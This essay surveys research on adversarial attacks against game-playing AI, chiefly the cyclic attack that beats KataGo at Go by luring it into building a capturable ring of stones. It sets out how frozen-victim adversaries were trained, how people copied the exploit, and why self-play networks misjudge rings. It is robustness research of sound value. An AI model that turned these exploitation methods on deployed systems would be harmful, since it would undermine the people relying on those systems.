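Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated robots that play simple sports. Another team had trained these robots by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. In You Shall Not Pass, one humanoid robot tries to run across a finish line and another tries to stop it. The blocker trained by self-play won 47% of its games against the runner.

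Gleave and colleagues froze the runner, so that it stopped learning, and trained a new blocker against it. Freezing the victim makes the attacker's problem much simpler. Let $T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$ describe what happens in situation $s$ when the adversary takes action $a_\alpha$ and the victim takes action $a_\nu$. If the victim always follows the same policy $\pi_\nu$, the adversary faces

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

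The victim's behaviour is now a fixed part of the environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can search for a best response to it. The attacker has to see what the victim does but doesn't need to look inside its network. Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as its victim. Training an adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

The new blocker won 86% of its games without standing up. It fell to the ground and lay there contorted, and the runner fell over without the two robots touching.

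To find out why, the team hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed value. The blinded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of the time. But it beat the adversary in 99% of games, so the adversary must have been winning by influencing what the runner saw. Unfamiliar behaviour alone did not have this effect, since blockers that moved at random or not at all each won less than 1% of their games.

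The attack was less effective when the adversary had less freedom. In a sumo game, where a robot that falls over loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, fewer than ordinary self-play opponents did. It did badly against four-legged robots, whose simpler bodies gave it fewer joint positions to confuse the victim with. Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the team then trained a new adversary that tripped the runner instead.

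Wang and colleagues point out that these robots were worse than people at their sports, and that an opponent could often win by causing small changes in a robot's movements. A superhuman Go program that examines thousands of positions before each move should be much harder to disrupt.

### Training an opponent for KataGo

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo as their target because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Their attacker's only advantage over an ordinary player was that it could query KataGo's network, which anyone who downloads the open-source program can do. The attacker had no access to the network's weights, and during a game it could only place stones or pass.

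The adversary learned through a modified version of the AlphaZero training loop. It played against a frozen KataGo network instead of a copy of itself. It trained only on data from its own turns, since the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

The team also had to change the search. An ordinary self-play program searches as if its opponent chose moves the same way it does, which is a bad assumption when the opponent is a different program. In the modified search, the adversary picks its own moves with the usual formula but draws KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy network.

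This makes the modified search rate traps highly. Suppose a move wins if KataGo replies wrongly and loses if it replies correctly. An ordinary search would find the correct reply and rate the move close to −1, a certain loss. If KataGo's network gives the wrong reply a 95% probability, the modified search rates the same move at 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.90. The adversary can therefore learn to play moves that any careful opponent would punish.

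The forecast is imperfect because it uses only KataGo's policy network, which is weaker than the network combined with the search KataGo normally runs before it moves. The team also built a version that runs this search at each of KataGo's simulated turns, but that multiplies the computation by KataGo's search budget. They used the simpler version for most experiments. In five games that the adversary had lost from a winning position, it would have found the right move every time with the more accurate forecast, although one case required simulating 10,000 visits by KataGo and another 100,000.

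A new adversary starts with random weights and would lose every game against a strong KataGo network, so the team trained it against a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. KataGo's developers have published networks from throughout its training. The adversary started against an early one and moved to a later one each time it won more than half of its games. For the longer of the two attacks, the team then raised KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary also inherited KataGo's auxiliary training targets, such as who will own each point, so it could learn even from games it lost. Its network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network it faced.

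Wang and colleagues looked for non-transitivity, where the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats people, and people beat the adversary. A high win rate alone would not count as an attack, because a better training method might produce a program that is simply stronger than KataGo, which would reveal no special weakness.

### Winning by a pass

A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. Human players then agree which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them, and remove them before counting the score. Computer Go often uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, which score the board without removing dead stones. If an area contains stones of both colours, its empty points belong to nobody, even if one side's stones there are dead.

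The first adversary used this rule. It secured one corner of the board and scattered stones through the rest, which KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed before capturing the scattered stones. The adversary passed too and won, because its corner scored and most of KataGo's territory did not.

The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time, which played without search, at about the level of a weak professional. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics chip, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning after its last move was always above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 135 points one move before it lost by 86.

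Critics objected that KataGo had lost on a technicality. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) wrote that players usually capture dead stones before applying these rules, and that the adversary would lose under realistic scoring. Wang and colleagues answered that KataGo had trained on variants of these rules more than on any others. They had also set it to play by these rules and switched off the options that make it pass early as a courtesy to human opponents. KataGo therefore did make a mistake under the rules it was playing by, but the critics are right that this trick would not win a normal game between people.

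The passing attack was also easy to stop. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits per move, and KataGo became immune at around 32. Without search, KataGo could lose to opponents with hardly any strategy. A hand-written program that played random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White, and an older KataGo network lost every game to an opponent that played completely random moves. KataGo needed only four visits per move to defeat these attacks.

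The team then wrote a rule that forbade KataGo to pass until its only remaining moves were inside completely safe territory. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The rule created a small new weakness, because in some positions whichever player moves first loses stones, so passing is correct. Another adversary learned to set up such positions.

### The cyclic attack

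Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure against the patched KataGo, which could no longer lose by passing too early. The new adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the entire ring. It worked just as well after the team removed the patch, so the patch had not caused the weakness. The table shows the adversary's results against KataGo without the patch, using only 600 visits per move for the adversary.

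| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that at 512 visits per move, KataGo is already more than 600 Elo points stronger than the best human player. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

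These results put a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If two players take each colour equally often, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, perfect play by both sides averages 0. At 4,096 visits, KataGo won 2.7% of games and lost 97.3%, for an average of −0.946, so its exploitability was at least about 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. At 10 million visits the bound is 0.44, but this estimate is less certain because it comes from only 50 games.

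Training the cyclic adversary took far more computation than training the passing one: the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one V100, or 14% of KataGo's training computation. Much of this went into running KataGo's deep searches late in the curriculum, and the adversary played fewer than 2% as many training games as KataGo had. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. Few people could afford such a training run, but once the run had exposed the weakness, others could study the adversary's games and copy its attack without repeating the training.

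More search helped KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, identified the last position KataGo could still have won in each of ten games it lost. KataGo had played these games with 1,600 visits per move. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of the ten positions.

But an adversary trained against deeper search also learned to set deeper traps. In games against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. In games the fully trained adversary won at 10 million visits, the gap was 8.4 moves, so KataGo had to look further ahead to see the capture coming. Pelrine also examined five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move. With 1 billion visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

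### How one game went

*Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, includes Pelrine's commentary on a typical game. The patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary played White.

The adversary played poor moves from the start. By move 9, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was over 90%, and a strong human in its position would also have had a large advantage. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere, the adversary stayed close to the edges and let KataGo dominate the centre. Pelrine suspects this helped the adversary later, because a player who is very strong in an area can safely ignore many of the opponent's moves there.

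At move 74, the adversary started to use its "dead" stones as part of an encirclement. Over the next hundred or so moves, it surrounded KataGo's stones in the top left. Those stones had formed a group that connected back to itself in a ring. Such rings are rare in ordinary games, and KataGo's network is bad at judging whether they are safe.

At move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks even someone who had been playing for a few months might have found one of the moves that would have saved it. KataGo played elsewhere, and the ring could no longer escape. The adversary won by 83.5 points after another 109 moves.

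In most of the games KataGo loses this way, its estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before it loses the ring.

Sometimes the estimate swings back and forth before its final drop. In another game on the same page, KataGo played White with 4,096 visits. Its estimated chance of winning was 91% at move 248 and below 1% at its next turn. By move 254 it was back above 99%. It fell below 1% again at move 266, rose to 99% at move 268, then dropped below 1% at move 272 and stayed there. The adversary captured the ring on the next move and won by 140.5 points. The adversary's estimates tend to change more slowly and be less extreme.

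Pelrine examined ten games that the adversary lost, and in all of them it had built a ring or come within one stone of it. In four, it could have captured the ring but let KataGo save it, sometimes because its search had wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, although its moves could also have been routine ones for finishing a game it was winning easily.

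### A bad player with one good trick

Apart from this trick, the cyclic adversary plays Go badly. *Human games*, another page on the project's website, reports that Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points. The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary on the Go server KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

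The adversary was at a slight disadvantage in these games because its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than a person's. The team doubts that better predictions would have helped much, since the adversary also did worse against versions of KataGo it had not trained to beat.

People can use the same trick. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then played without help from a computer. He built a group for the program to surround, so that the program's stones would form a ring. Then he surrounded the ring and made its capture certain before the program reacted. He also kept enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

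He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was the strongest program available to play on KGS. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

Pelrine even won after giving JBXKata005 nine handicap stones, which are free moves at the start of the game. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with this advantage would beat any opponent, human or computer, practically every time. Shin, by contrast, had received two handicap stones against KataGo.

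The trained adversary did much worse than Pelrine when it switched opponents. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero. Both programs were playing at a superhuman level, where even the best people almost never beat them, so these few wins are still significant. The adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies, so it repeatedly mispredicted its new opponents' moves.

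Pelrine could adapt, and he won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other people have since used the trick against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. The weakness is therefore common among strong Go programs, but the moves that best exploit it depend on the network. For example, adversaries trained against the strongest KataGo network did worse against an older one, even though it was weaker.

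### Is Go special?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Studies of other agents and games can help to test this, but many of them show only that an agent makes a mistake in a position the researchers chose. That is a weaker result than an attack, and much easier to get, because an attacker has to start from a normal position and win using only legal moves.

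Timbers and colleagues attacked AlphaZero in Go by training an approximate best response to it, using a method similar to Wang's. Their search also drew AlphaZero's replies from its policy network, while the real AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move.

Without a curriculum, the attacker won roughly 20% of games against standard AlphaZero. It won about 40% against a variant that learned to evaluate positions partly from its own later evaluations instead of only from final results. The variant won about 77% of its games against standard AlphaZero, so choosing between them by a direct match would have favoured the more exploitable program.

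Timbers and colleagues then raised AlphaZero's simulations in stages from one to 800, and report that this brought the attacker's win rate to around 90%. Wang and colleagues report win rates of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 simulations. They also estimate that this AlphaZero was between a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman in strength, so it was a much weaker opponent than KataGo at 4,096 visits.

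AlphaZero has none of KataGo's hand-written inputs, such as the one for ladders, so those inputs cannot be the only reason that self-play Go programs are exploitable. But the attacker could have achieved a high win rate either by finding a simple trick or by becoming a good Go player. Unlike Wang's team, Timbers and colleagues did not test their attacker against people.

The same method worked in poker. Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong program for two-player Texas hold'em, the attacker won about 1.26 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). A player who folded every hand would lose only about 0.75. An older attack designed for poker had won as much as 4.02 per hand against the original Slumbot. So strong programs can be highly exploitable in games other than Go, although Slumbot computes its strategy differently from AlphaZero.

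Lan and colleagues looked for mistakes that Go programs make in individual positions. They took positions from real games, added one or two stones that didn't affect who was winning or what the best move was, and checked whether a program's evaluation or choice of move changed.

They used KataGo with 800 simulations as an examiner to decide which stones were meaningless. An added stone counted as meaningless if it changed the examiner's estimate of the player's chance of winning by no more than 0.1. The new stones could also mislead the examiner, so the team made it consider the move that had been best before those stones were added. A change counted as a success only if the program had been right about the original position and was badly wrong about the altered one.

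By adding two stones, the team could make the networks of four leading programs choose a losing move in more than 90% of games. Search made the attack succeed less often but did not stop it. At 50 simulations per move, KataGo misjudged who was winning in 58% of the AlphaGo Zero self-play games the team tested, and chose a losing move in 68%. In one example, KataGo saved four of its own stones when it could have killed a large white group.

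Three amateur players checked a sample of the results. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases. They recognised all of the mistakes the programs made without search but only 70% of those they made with it, because search had removed the most obvious ones.

The method worked on positions from professional and amateur human games as well as from programs' games. KataGo can therefore make mistakes in positions very close to ones that people reached, not just in the strange positions that an adversary creates.

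However, Lan and colleagues say that they could not guide a program into these positions during a game. Wang and colleagues note that the altered game record makes it look as if KataGo had chosen to waste a move, and that an attacker who could force it to do so would have easier ways to win. The study by Lan and colleagues therefore reveals errors but doesn't show that an opponent could exploit them. They called it an open problem to train an opponent that could steer KataGo into its blind spots and win under realistic scoring, and the cyclic attack did this.

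In chess, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) looks for errors without needing to know the right answer. It tests Leela Chess Zero, the self-play program from the comparison with Maia, at 400 search steps per position. The program's evaluation should stay the same when the board is mirrored. It should also stay the same after a player makes the only legal move, after adjusting for the change of turn. If the two evaluations differ, at least one is wrong.

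The study applies these checks to 400,000 positions from a database of games. It also rotates and reflects 200,000 artificial positions without pawns, where the direction of the board doesn't matter. These tests can expose contradictions in a program that is too strong for people to correct. But they don't involve an opponent, so an inconsistent evaluation doesn't mean that anyone could force Leela into that position or exploit the mistake.

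*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) introduces MADRID, a similar test for team games, and applies it to TiZero, a program that controls a whole team in simulated eleven-a-side football. TiZero learned from scratch through self-play, with hand-designed rewards and a hand-designed sequence of training tasks.

MADRID divides the pitch into a grid and searches each part for starting situations where TiZero does much worse than it could have done. It keeps the worst cases, makes small changes to them and tests the new versions, gradually building a varied collection of failures. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a later account of the project, reports that the failures included poor finishing in front of goal and a misunderstanding of the offside rule. Both are basic mistakes by human standards. But MADRID places the players and the ball itself,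 while a rival team would have to create those situations in a real match.

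## Why do the programs misjudge circular groups?

KataGo loses to the cyclic attack because it treats a large ring of its own stones as safe when the opponent can capture it.

Neighbouring stones of one colour form a chain and share their liberties, the empty points next to them. A player captures a chain by filling its last liberty. An eye is an empty space enclosed by a group. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) explains that a group with only one eye can still be captured, because the opponent can fill its other liberties and then the eye. A group with two eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill one eye first, and the rules forbid that move since the stone would have no liberties.

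If two groups surround each other and neither has two eyes, the players race to capture. On each turn, a player fills one of the other group's liberties, and the group that runs out first comes off the board. Predicting the winner mostly means counting liberties.

### Counting round a ring

David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network gets this count wrong on rings. The KataGo networks that lost to the cyclic attack were convolutional. In each layer, every point on the board combines information from the points right next to it, so information about a distant stone takes many layers to arrive, a process Wu compares to a game of telephone.

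Suppose a stone receives a count of three liberties from the stone to its east and has one liberty of its own to the north. It then passes a count of four to the west. This method works on a chain that branches like a tree, because every branch has an end where the count can start. A ring has no end, so a count can travel all the way round to where it began, and the network then adds the same liberties again.

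In a Go forum post quoted in *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu suggests that the network may also count the same eye more than once. A ring with one eye would then seem to have two, which would make it impossible to capture. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because they appear constantly in training and a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape.

A correct method would keep track of which stones it had already counted, but this would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn. Programmers make a similar mistake when they write a search that doesn't mark the places it has visited, which works on trees but fails on loops.

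The numbers below are invented. Black's ring and the White group around it have six liberties each, and neither has an eye. It is Black's turn, so Black can capture White first by filling its liberties now. But the program playing Black counts each of the ring's liberties twice, rates the ring as safe, and plays elsewhere. White then fills one of the ring's liberties, and Black faces the same choice again. Each row shows the position on Black's turn if Black keeps playing elsewhere.

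| Ring's true liberties | Program's count | White's liberties | Who can win the race | Who the program expects to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 6 | Black | Black |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | White | Black |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | White | Black |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | White | Black |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | White | White |

Black loses the race after a single move elsewhere, but the doubled count hides this until White is two moves from capturing the ring. This would fit how KataGo's estimated chance of winning often collapses just before it loses the ring. A real network doesn't count this neatly, and KataGo's search can also reveal the danger earlier. Wu called his account an oversimplification, but said he was more than 70% confident it was broadly right.

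### What happens when the ring is broken

Wu edited positions that KataGo misjudged. When he cut the ring but kept the group inside it surrounded, KataGo judged the position correctly. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the group inside.

Wang and colleagues made even smaller changes. In one position, they swapped the colours of two neighbouring stones. This broke the ring but didn't change the score, the best next moves, or any group's liberties or chances of survival. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

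These tests are strong evidence that the ring itself triggers the error, but weaker evidence for double counting, because another faulty method might also fail only on rings.

Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, for intact and broken rings. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. The two positions produced similar activations at layer 25, but at layer 26, two or three channels differed across the entire board.

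The same channels stood out when the team gave one ring position to two versions of KataGo, only one of which had trained on such positions. They did not stand out when the ring was already broken and the team moved a stone that didn't matter, so they seem to be connected specifically with rings.

The team compared only a few positions, however, and the two versions of KataGo had already begun to differ sharply around layer 21. The channels may reflect an error in an earlier layer, and their activations don't show whether the network is counting anything twice. A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a post about Leela Zero's network, points out that overcounting may depend on context and happen inconsistently, which would make it hard to find.

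### Would a different network design help?

The open-source programs that lost to the cyclic attack all had convolutional networks, so that design was an obvious possible cause. To test this, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, in which each part of the board can draw information from every other part within a single layer. The transformer had 16 layers and learned only from self-play games by transformers.

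The transformer reached roughly the level of the best human professionals at 32,768 visits per move. The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, where the team estimated that the transformer was slightly stronger than any human player in history.

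Pelrine beat the transformer with the same cyclic attack he had used to beat KataGo. According to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, he made sure the groups surrounding the ring had plenty of liberties. The program would then have had to notice the danger early to save its stones.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the longer version of the paper, describes a test of whether the tuned adversary had found a weakness peculiar to transformers. The team trained a small convolutional network by self-play with similar settings, and the adversary beat it too.

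The transformer also failed the broken-ring test. On an 11×11 board with a ring, Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White an average 79.9% chance of winning. When the team changed one stone to break the ring, White's estimated chance fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer judged the intact ring correctly. Having too few layers is a less convincing explanation on a board this small than on a full-sized one, where a network with only 16 layers might struggle to combine information from across the board. The team does not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

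This result is evidence against the convolution part of Wu's explanation. The counting part could still be right, because a transformer might also learn a shortcut that works on everything except circular groups.

A network's design affects how often it makes this mistake. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a convolutional network with one that mixed convolutional and transformer blocks, both trained on human games. In games against the cyclic adversary, started from 24 positions that already contained a ring, the convolutional network lost 70% and the mixed network lost 24%. However, the adversary had not trained against either network, and Tseng's transformer also looked fairly safe until the adversary adapted to it.

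KataGo has since adopted a transformer-based design. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These improvements in ordinary play may not protect KataGo from the cyclic attack, since it was already superhuman at ordinary play when it lost to that attack.

### Too few rings to learn from

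Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. A notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years. Even a faulty count often gives the right answer, because many of these groups do have enough liberties or eyes to survive. A network that learned the correct method would therefore gain almost nothing in training, and would use capacity that could improve its play in all the other games.

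The best evidence for this explanation is that KataGo's judgement changed after its developers supplied more examples. In December 2022, they began running 0.08% of self-play games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Wu reported that KataGo's judgement of many rings changed dramatically within two months. The existing network design could evidently learn much of what it had been missing.

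The extra examples did not completely solve the problem, and retrained adversaries found other rings that KataGo misjudged. Rings vary in size, eyes, liberties, and whether the group inside is alive, so there are a vast number of cases. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play produces plenty of them. Wu thinks too little of what the network learns from ordinary fights carries over to rings.

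Missing training data also seems to explain another of the transformer's weaknesses. It won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after misplaying the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner sequence. Early versions of KataGo had the same problem until its developers added positions from the sequence to its training. Tseng's team did not have those positions, and their transformer had the same weakness despite its very different design.

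A network can also misjudge a common shape when exceptions to the usual rule are rare. Tseng and colleagues discovered a "gift attack" on KataGo that doesn't involve a circular group. KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, and the adversary captures both by playing a single stone. KataGo would normally capture that stone in return, but this would recreate the position from before KataGo added its stone, which the superko rule forbids. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, explains that the adversary sets up this exchange to bring one of its dead groups back to life.

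Wu found that the network's outputs for these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. In almost every position, the exact version of the rule makes no difference. The shape is fairly common in real games, where a different order of moves usually makes the recapture legal and the gift harmless. His best guess is that the network learned to treat the shape as harmless and never learned the exception.

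Search fixes the gift error more easily than the ring error because the gift error has serious consequences within two or three moves, whereas the decisive mistake in a cyclic attack can come much longer before the capture. The gift adversary won 91% of games against a late-2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, but its success rate fell sharply above about 1,000 visits.

### Training against a copy

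Self-play alone is unlikely to supply the missing examples, because a program rarely tries a tactic it undervalues. If both players wrongly evaluate a ring as safe, the attacker is unlikely to surround it or the defender to protect it. The game then ends with the ring still on the board, counting towards its owner's score, and training on that result reinforces the mistake.

Random exploration is unlikely to break this cycle, because capturing a large ring takes many moves. For example, if the attacker needs five moves that the network rates as pointless and plays with a probability of 1% each, the network would play all five in only one attempt in ten billion. The cyclic adversary could find the attack more easily because its search predicted that KataGo would neglect the ring.

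Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is the likely remaining cause once convolution is ruled out. They reason that facing a single opponent with the same strength and way of thinking may discourage exploration. They also mention deep learning in general as a possible cause. The programs they studied combined deep learning with self-play, so their experiments cannot separate the two effects. A better test would be to train a similarly strong network without self-play and attack it just as hard.

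### Why researchers expected self-play to be safer

Wang and colleagues had reason to expect that KataGo would be hard to exploit. If a trick is easy to find, self-play will tend to find it and train the agent to resist it. Idealised forms of self-play, such as fictitious play, also provably converge to an unexploitable Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy.

KataGo's training differs from fictitious play, its idealised version, which requires an exact best response at every step. An exact best response to KataGo would have captured its circular groups, and later strategies would have had to defend against this. KataGo's training instead copies the results of a search in which the opponent replies as KataGo would. The search looks for improvements against that opponent and can miss a strategy that depends on a mistake both sides share.

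KataGo also trains by playing against its current network, rather than against the average of its past strategies as in fictitious play, and it learns from a sliding window of recent games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that, for the network that lost to the original cyclic attack, this window held about 68 million of 2.9 billion training examples, or roughly 2%. The convergence proof also concerns the limit as the number of rounds grows, and Go is far too large for any practical training run to get close to that limit.

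Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) offered another reason for optimism in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, arguing that non-transitivity shrinks as players become more skilled. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top. Its height represents skill, and its width at each height represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The shape is wide in the middle, where players have many styles that counter each other, and narrows at the highest skill levels, where skill matters more than style.

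In the simplest version of the theory, strategies belong to layers $L_1, L_2, \ldots, L_k$, with the strongest in $L_1$. If $f(\pi_i, \pi_j)$ is the payoff to strategy $\pi_i$ against $\pi_j$, then

$$f(\pi_i, \pi_j) > 0 \quad \text{whenever } \pi_i \in L_i,\ \pi_j \in L_j \text{ and } i < j$$

Every strategy in a stronger layer beats every strategy in a weaker one, so cycles can occur only within a layer. Above the widest layer, each layer is the same size as the one below it or smaller.

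The middle layers can be enormous. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In their construction, players use their early moves to encode which strategy they are following. They then win or lose according to a fixed table of which strategy beats which, and this table can contain any pattern of cycles. People are unlikely to play such strategies, and under the spinning-top hypothesis, they are well below the top.

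If KataGo were near the top, it should beat almost any weak player. Yet it loses to an adversary that loses to a novice, and KataGo would easily beat that novice. In the strict layered version of the theory, this cycle would put all three in the same layer. Real games are less orderly, and Czarnecki and colleagues use looser groupings in their experiments. But a strategy in this theory specifies a move for every possible position, while matches against professionals test KataGo only in the positions those games reach. Its Elo rating is therefore weak evidence of how close it is to perfect play in other positions.

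The experiments behind the hypothesis were also unlikely to reveal this kind of weakness. For each game, the team created about 1,000 agents, mostly by varying the search settings and random seeds of standard programs, and did not train them to exploit one particular opponent. Their Go board was 3×3, whereas the original cyclic adversary won only on boards of at least 12×12.

Tseng and colleagues tested versions of the transformer saved throughout training and found that vulnerability to the cyclic adversaries appeared early and showed no sign of decreasing as the transformer got stronger. The weaker versions were not necessarily safer overall, because the adversaries had trained against strong networks and may have failed to exploit other weaknesses in the early ones.

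Czarnecki and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning can find strategies that beat their training opponents but remain highly exploitable. Ordinary self-play, with a single opponent, is guaranteed to keep improving only in games without cycles. In other games, their guarantee requires a population of training opponents that covers all the relevant styles at some level of skill. In their experiments, small populations got stuck in cycles, while populations above a critical size almost always reached the best strategy. For a game like Go, there is no simple way to work out that size without searching the whole tree of possible games.

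## Would training on human games have prevented the weakness?

People easily see the trap, which is a reason to think that training on human games would have prevented the weakness. *Game analysis* suggested that someone who had played for a few months might have saved the ring. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about the attack, calls the games shocking because KataGo throws away positions that even a weak human player would win. The novice's wins against the adversary in *Human games* also support this, although that adversary had trained to fool KataGo, not people. When people see that a ring is about to die, they save it, so the records of their games contain those moves. A network that learned to predict the moves might have to learn to recognise the danger.

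A policy network that had learned this could protect a program from the attack even if its value network had not learned it. For most of a cyclic attack, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99%, so most moves look about equally good. If every move has the same average evaluation $Q(a)$, the search chooses moves by $P(a)/(1+N(a))$ alone, and each move's visit count $N(a)$ ends up proportional to $P(a)$, the prior probability from the policy network.

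Suppose a policy network trained on human games gives the saving move a probability of 60%. The move then gets about 960 of 1,600 visits, and the program plays it without detecting that the ring was in danger. If a network trained by self-play instead gives the move 0.01%, which is more than an older KataGo network gave to some correct moves, the expected number of visits is 0.16, so the search will probably never try it.

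This is a good argument, but it holds only if a network trained on human games would predict the saving move when there is a ring on the board.

### A million human games

The most direct evidence on that assumption comes from Ju and colleagues, who were comparing network designs. They used human games for full-sized Go only because self-play would have required too many resources. They trained a convolutional network and one with added transformer blocks on a million games between players ranked 7 to 9 dan on Tygem, a Go server. Against four early KataGo networks, with five seconds per move, the convolutional network won 53.6% of its games and the one with transformer blocks won 60.9%.

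The team then took 24 positions with rings from games that the cyclic adversary had played against KataGo. The adversary played each network 30 times from each position, for a total of 720 games per network. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of its games, with losses ranging from 20% to 97% depending on the position. The mixed network lost 23.91% and did better than the convolutional network in all 24 positions. It also won at least half of its games from each position, which shows that every position could be won.

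Ju and colleagues also tested how well the networks predicted who would own the disputed stones at the end of the game. The networks gave each point a number from −1 for White to 1 for Black, and the team averaged the squared differences from the true values. A perfect prediction scores 0, a completely confident wrong one scores 4, and always answering 0, which favors neither player, scores 1. The convolutional network scored 2.58, worse than always answering 0. In 11 of the 24 games its error was above 3.6, which means it predicted the wrong owner with near certainty. The mixed network scored 1.07. Its predictions were almost perfect in a few games and bad in others, and on average they were no better than always answering 0.

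A network can therefore learn only from strong human players and still make KataGo's mistake, so human games alone are not enough to prevent it. We still don't know whether they help, because Ju and colleagues did not train the same networks by self-play on the full-sized board or run KataGo from the same 24 positions. The 70.44% can't be compared with the 97.3% of games that the adversary won against KataGo at 4,096 visits, because those games began on an empty board.

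Starting with the ring in place helps the adversary, which normally has to get its opponent to build one. A program that played more like a person might have protected the stones much earlier, or never joined them into a ring. But the adversary was also at a disadvantage, because it had never trained against these networks.

The networks were also small. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specially trained networks, warns that a network with six blocks of layers has too few to perceive the whole board, and may be unusually weak in large capturing races. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network had ten blocks of two convolutional layers each. If information moves one point per layer, 20 layers are just enough to carry it the 18 steps from one edge of the board to the other, leaving almost none to interpret it. KataGo made the same mistake with 40 blocks, so a larger network does not eliminate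 the weakness, but a larger imitator might have lost fewer games.

Ju and colleagues give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for the 70.44%. This is based on the number of games, but the 24 positions differed so much in difficulty that a margin of about 10 points is more realistic for ring positions in general. Neither margin covers the chance that a second training run would have produced a better or worse network. The gap between the two designs is too large and consistent to be explained by the team's choice of positions. Since both networks learned from the same games, the gap is evidence about design rather than the effect of human data.

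Even the team that ran the closest thing to a test of human data expected that training the mixed network by self-play would make it lose less often. KataGo's own record gives little support for this expectation.

### Copying moves without the reasons

Human games would fail to teach an imitation network to count a ring's liberties correctly, though people find this easy, because the network receives only the position and the move. A player who is worried about a ring can trace it stone by stone, count the liberties, and stop on returning to the first stone, but the game record includes none of this. Training does not distinguish between rules that predict the same moves, and on ordinary groups a faulty count leads to the same moves as a correct one.

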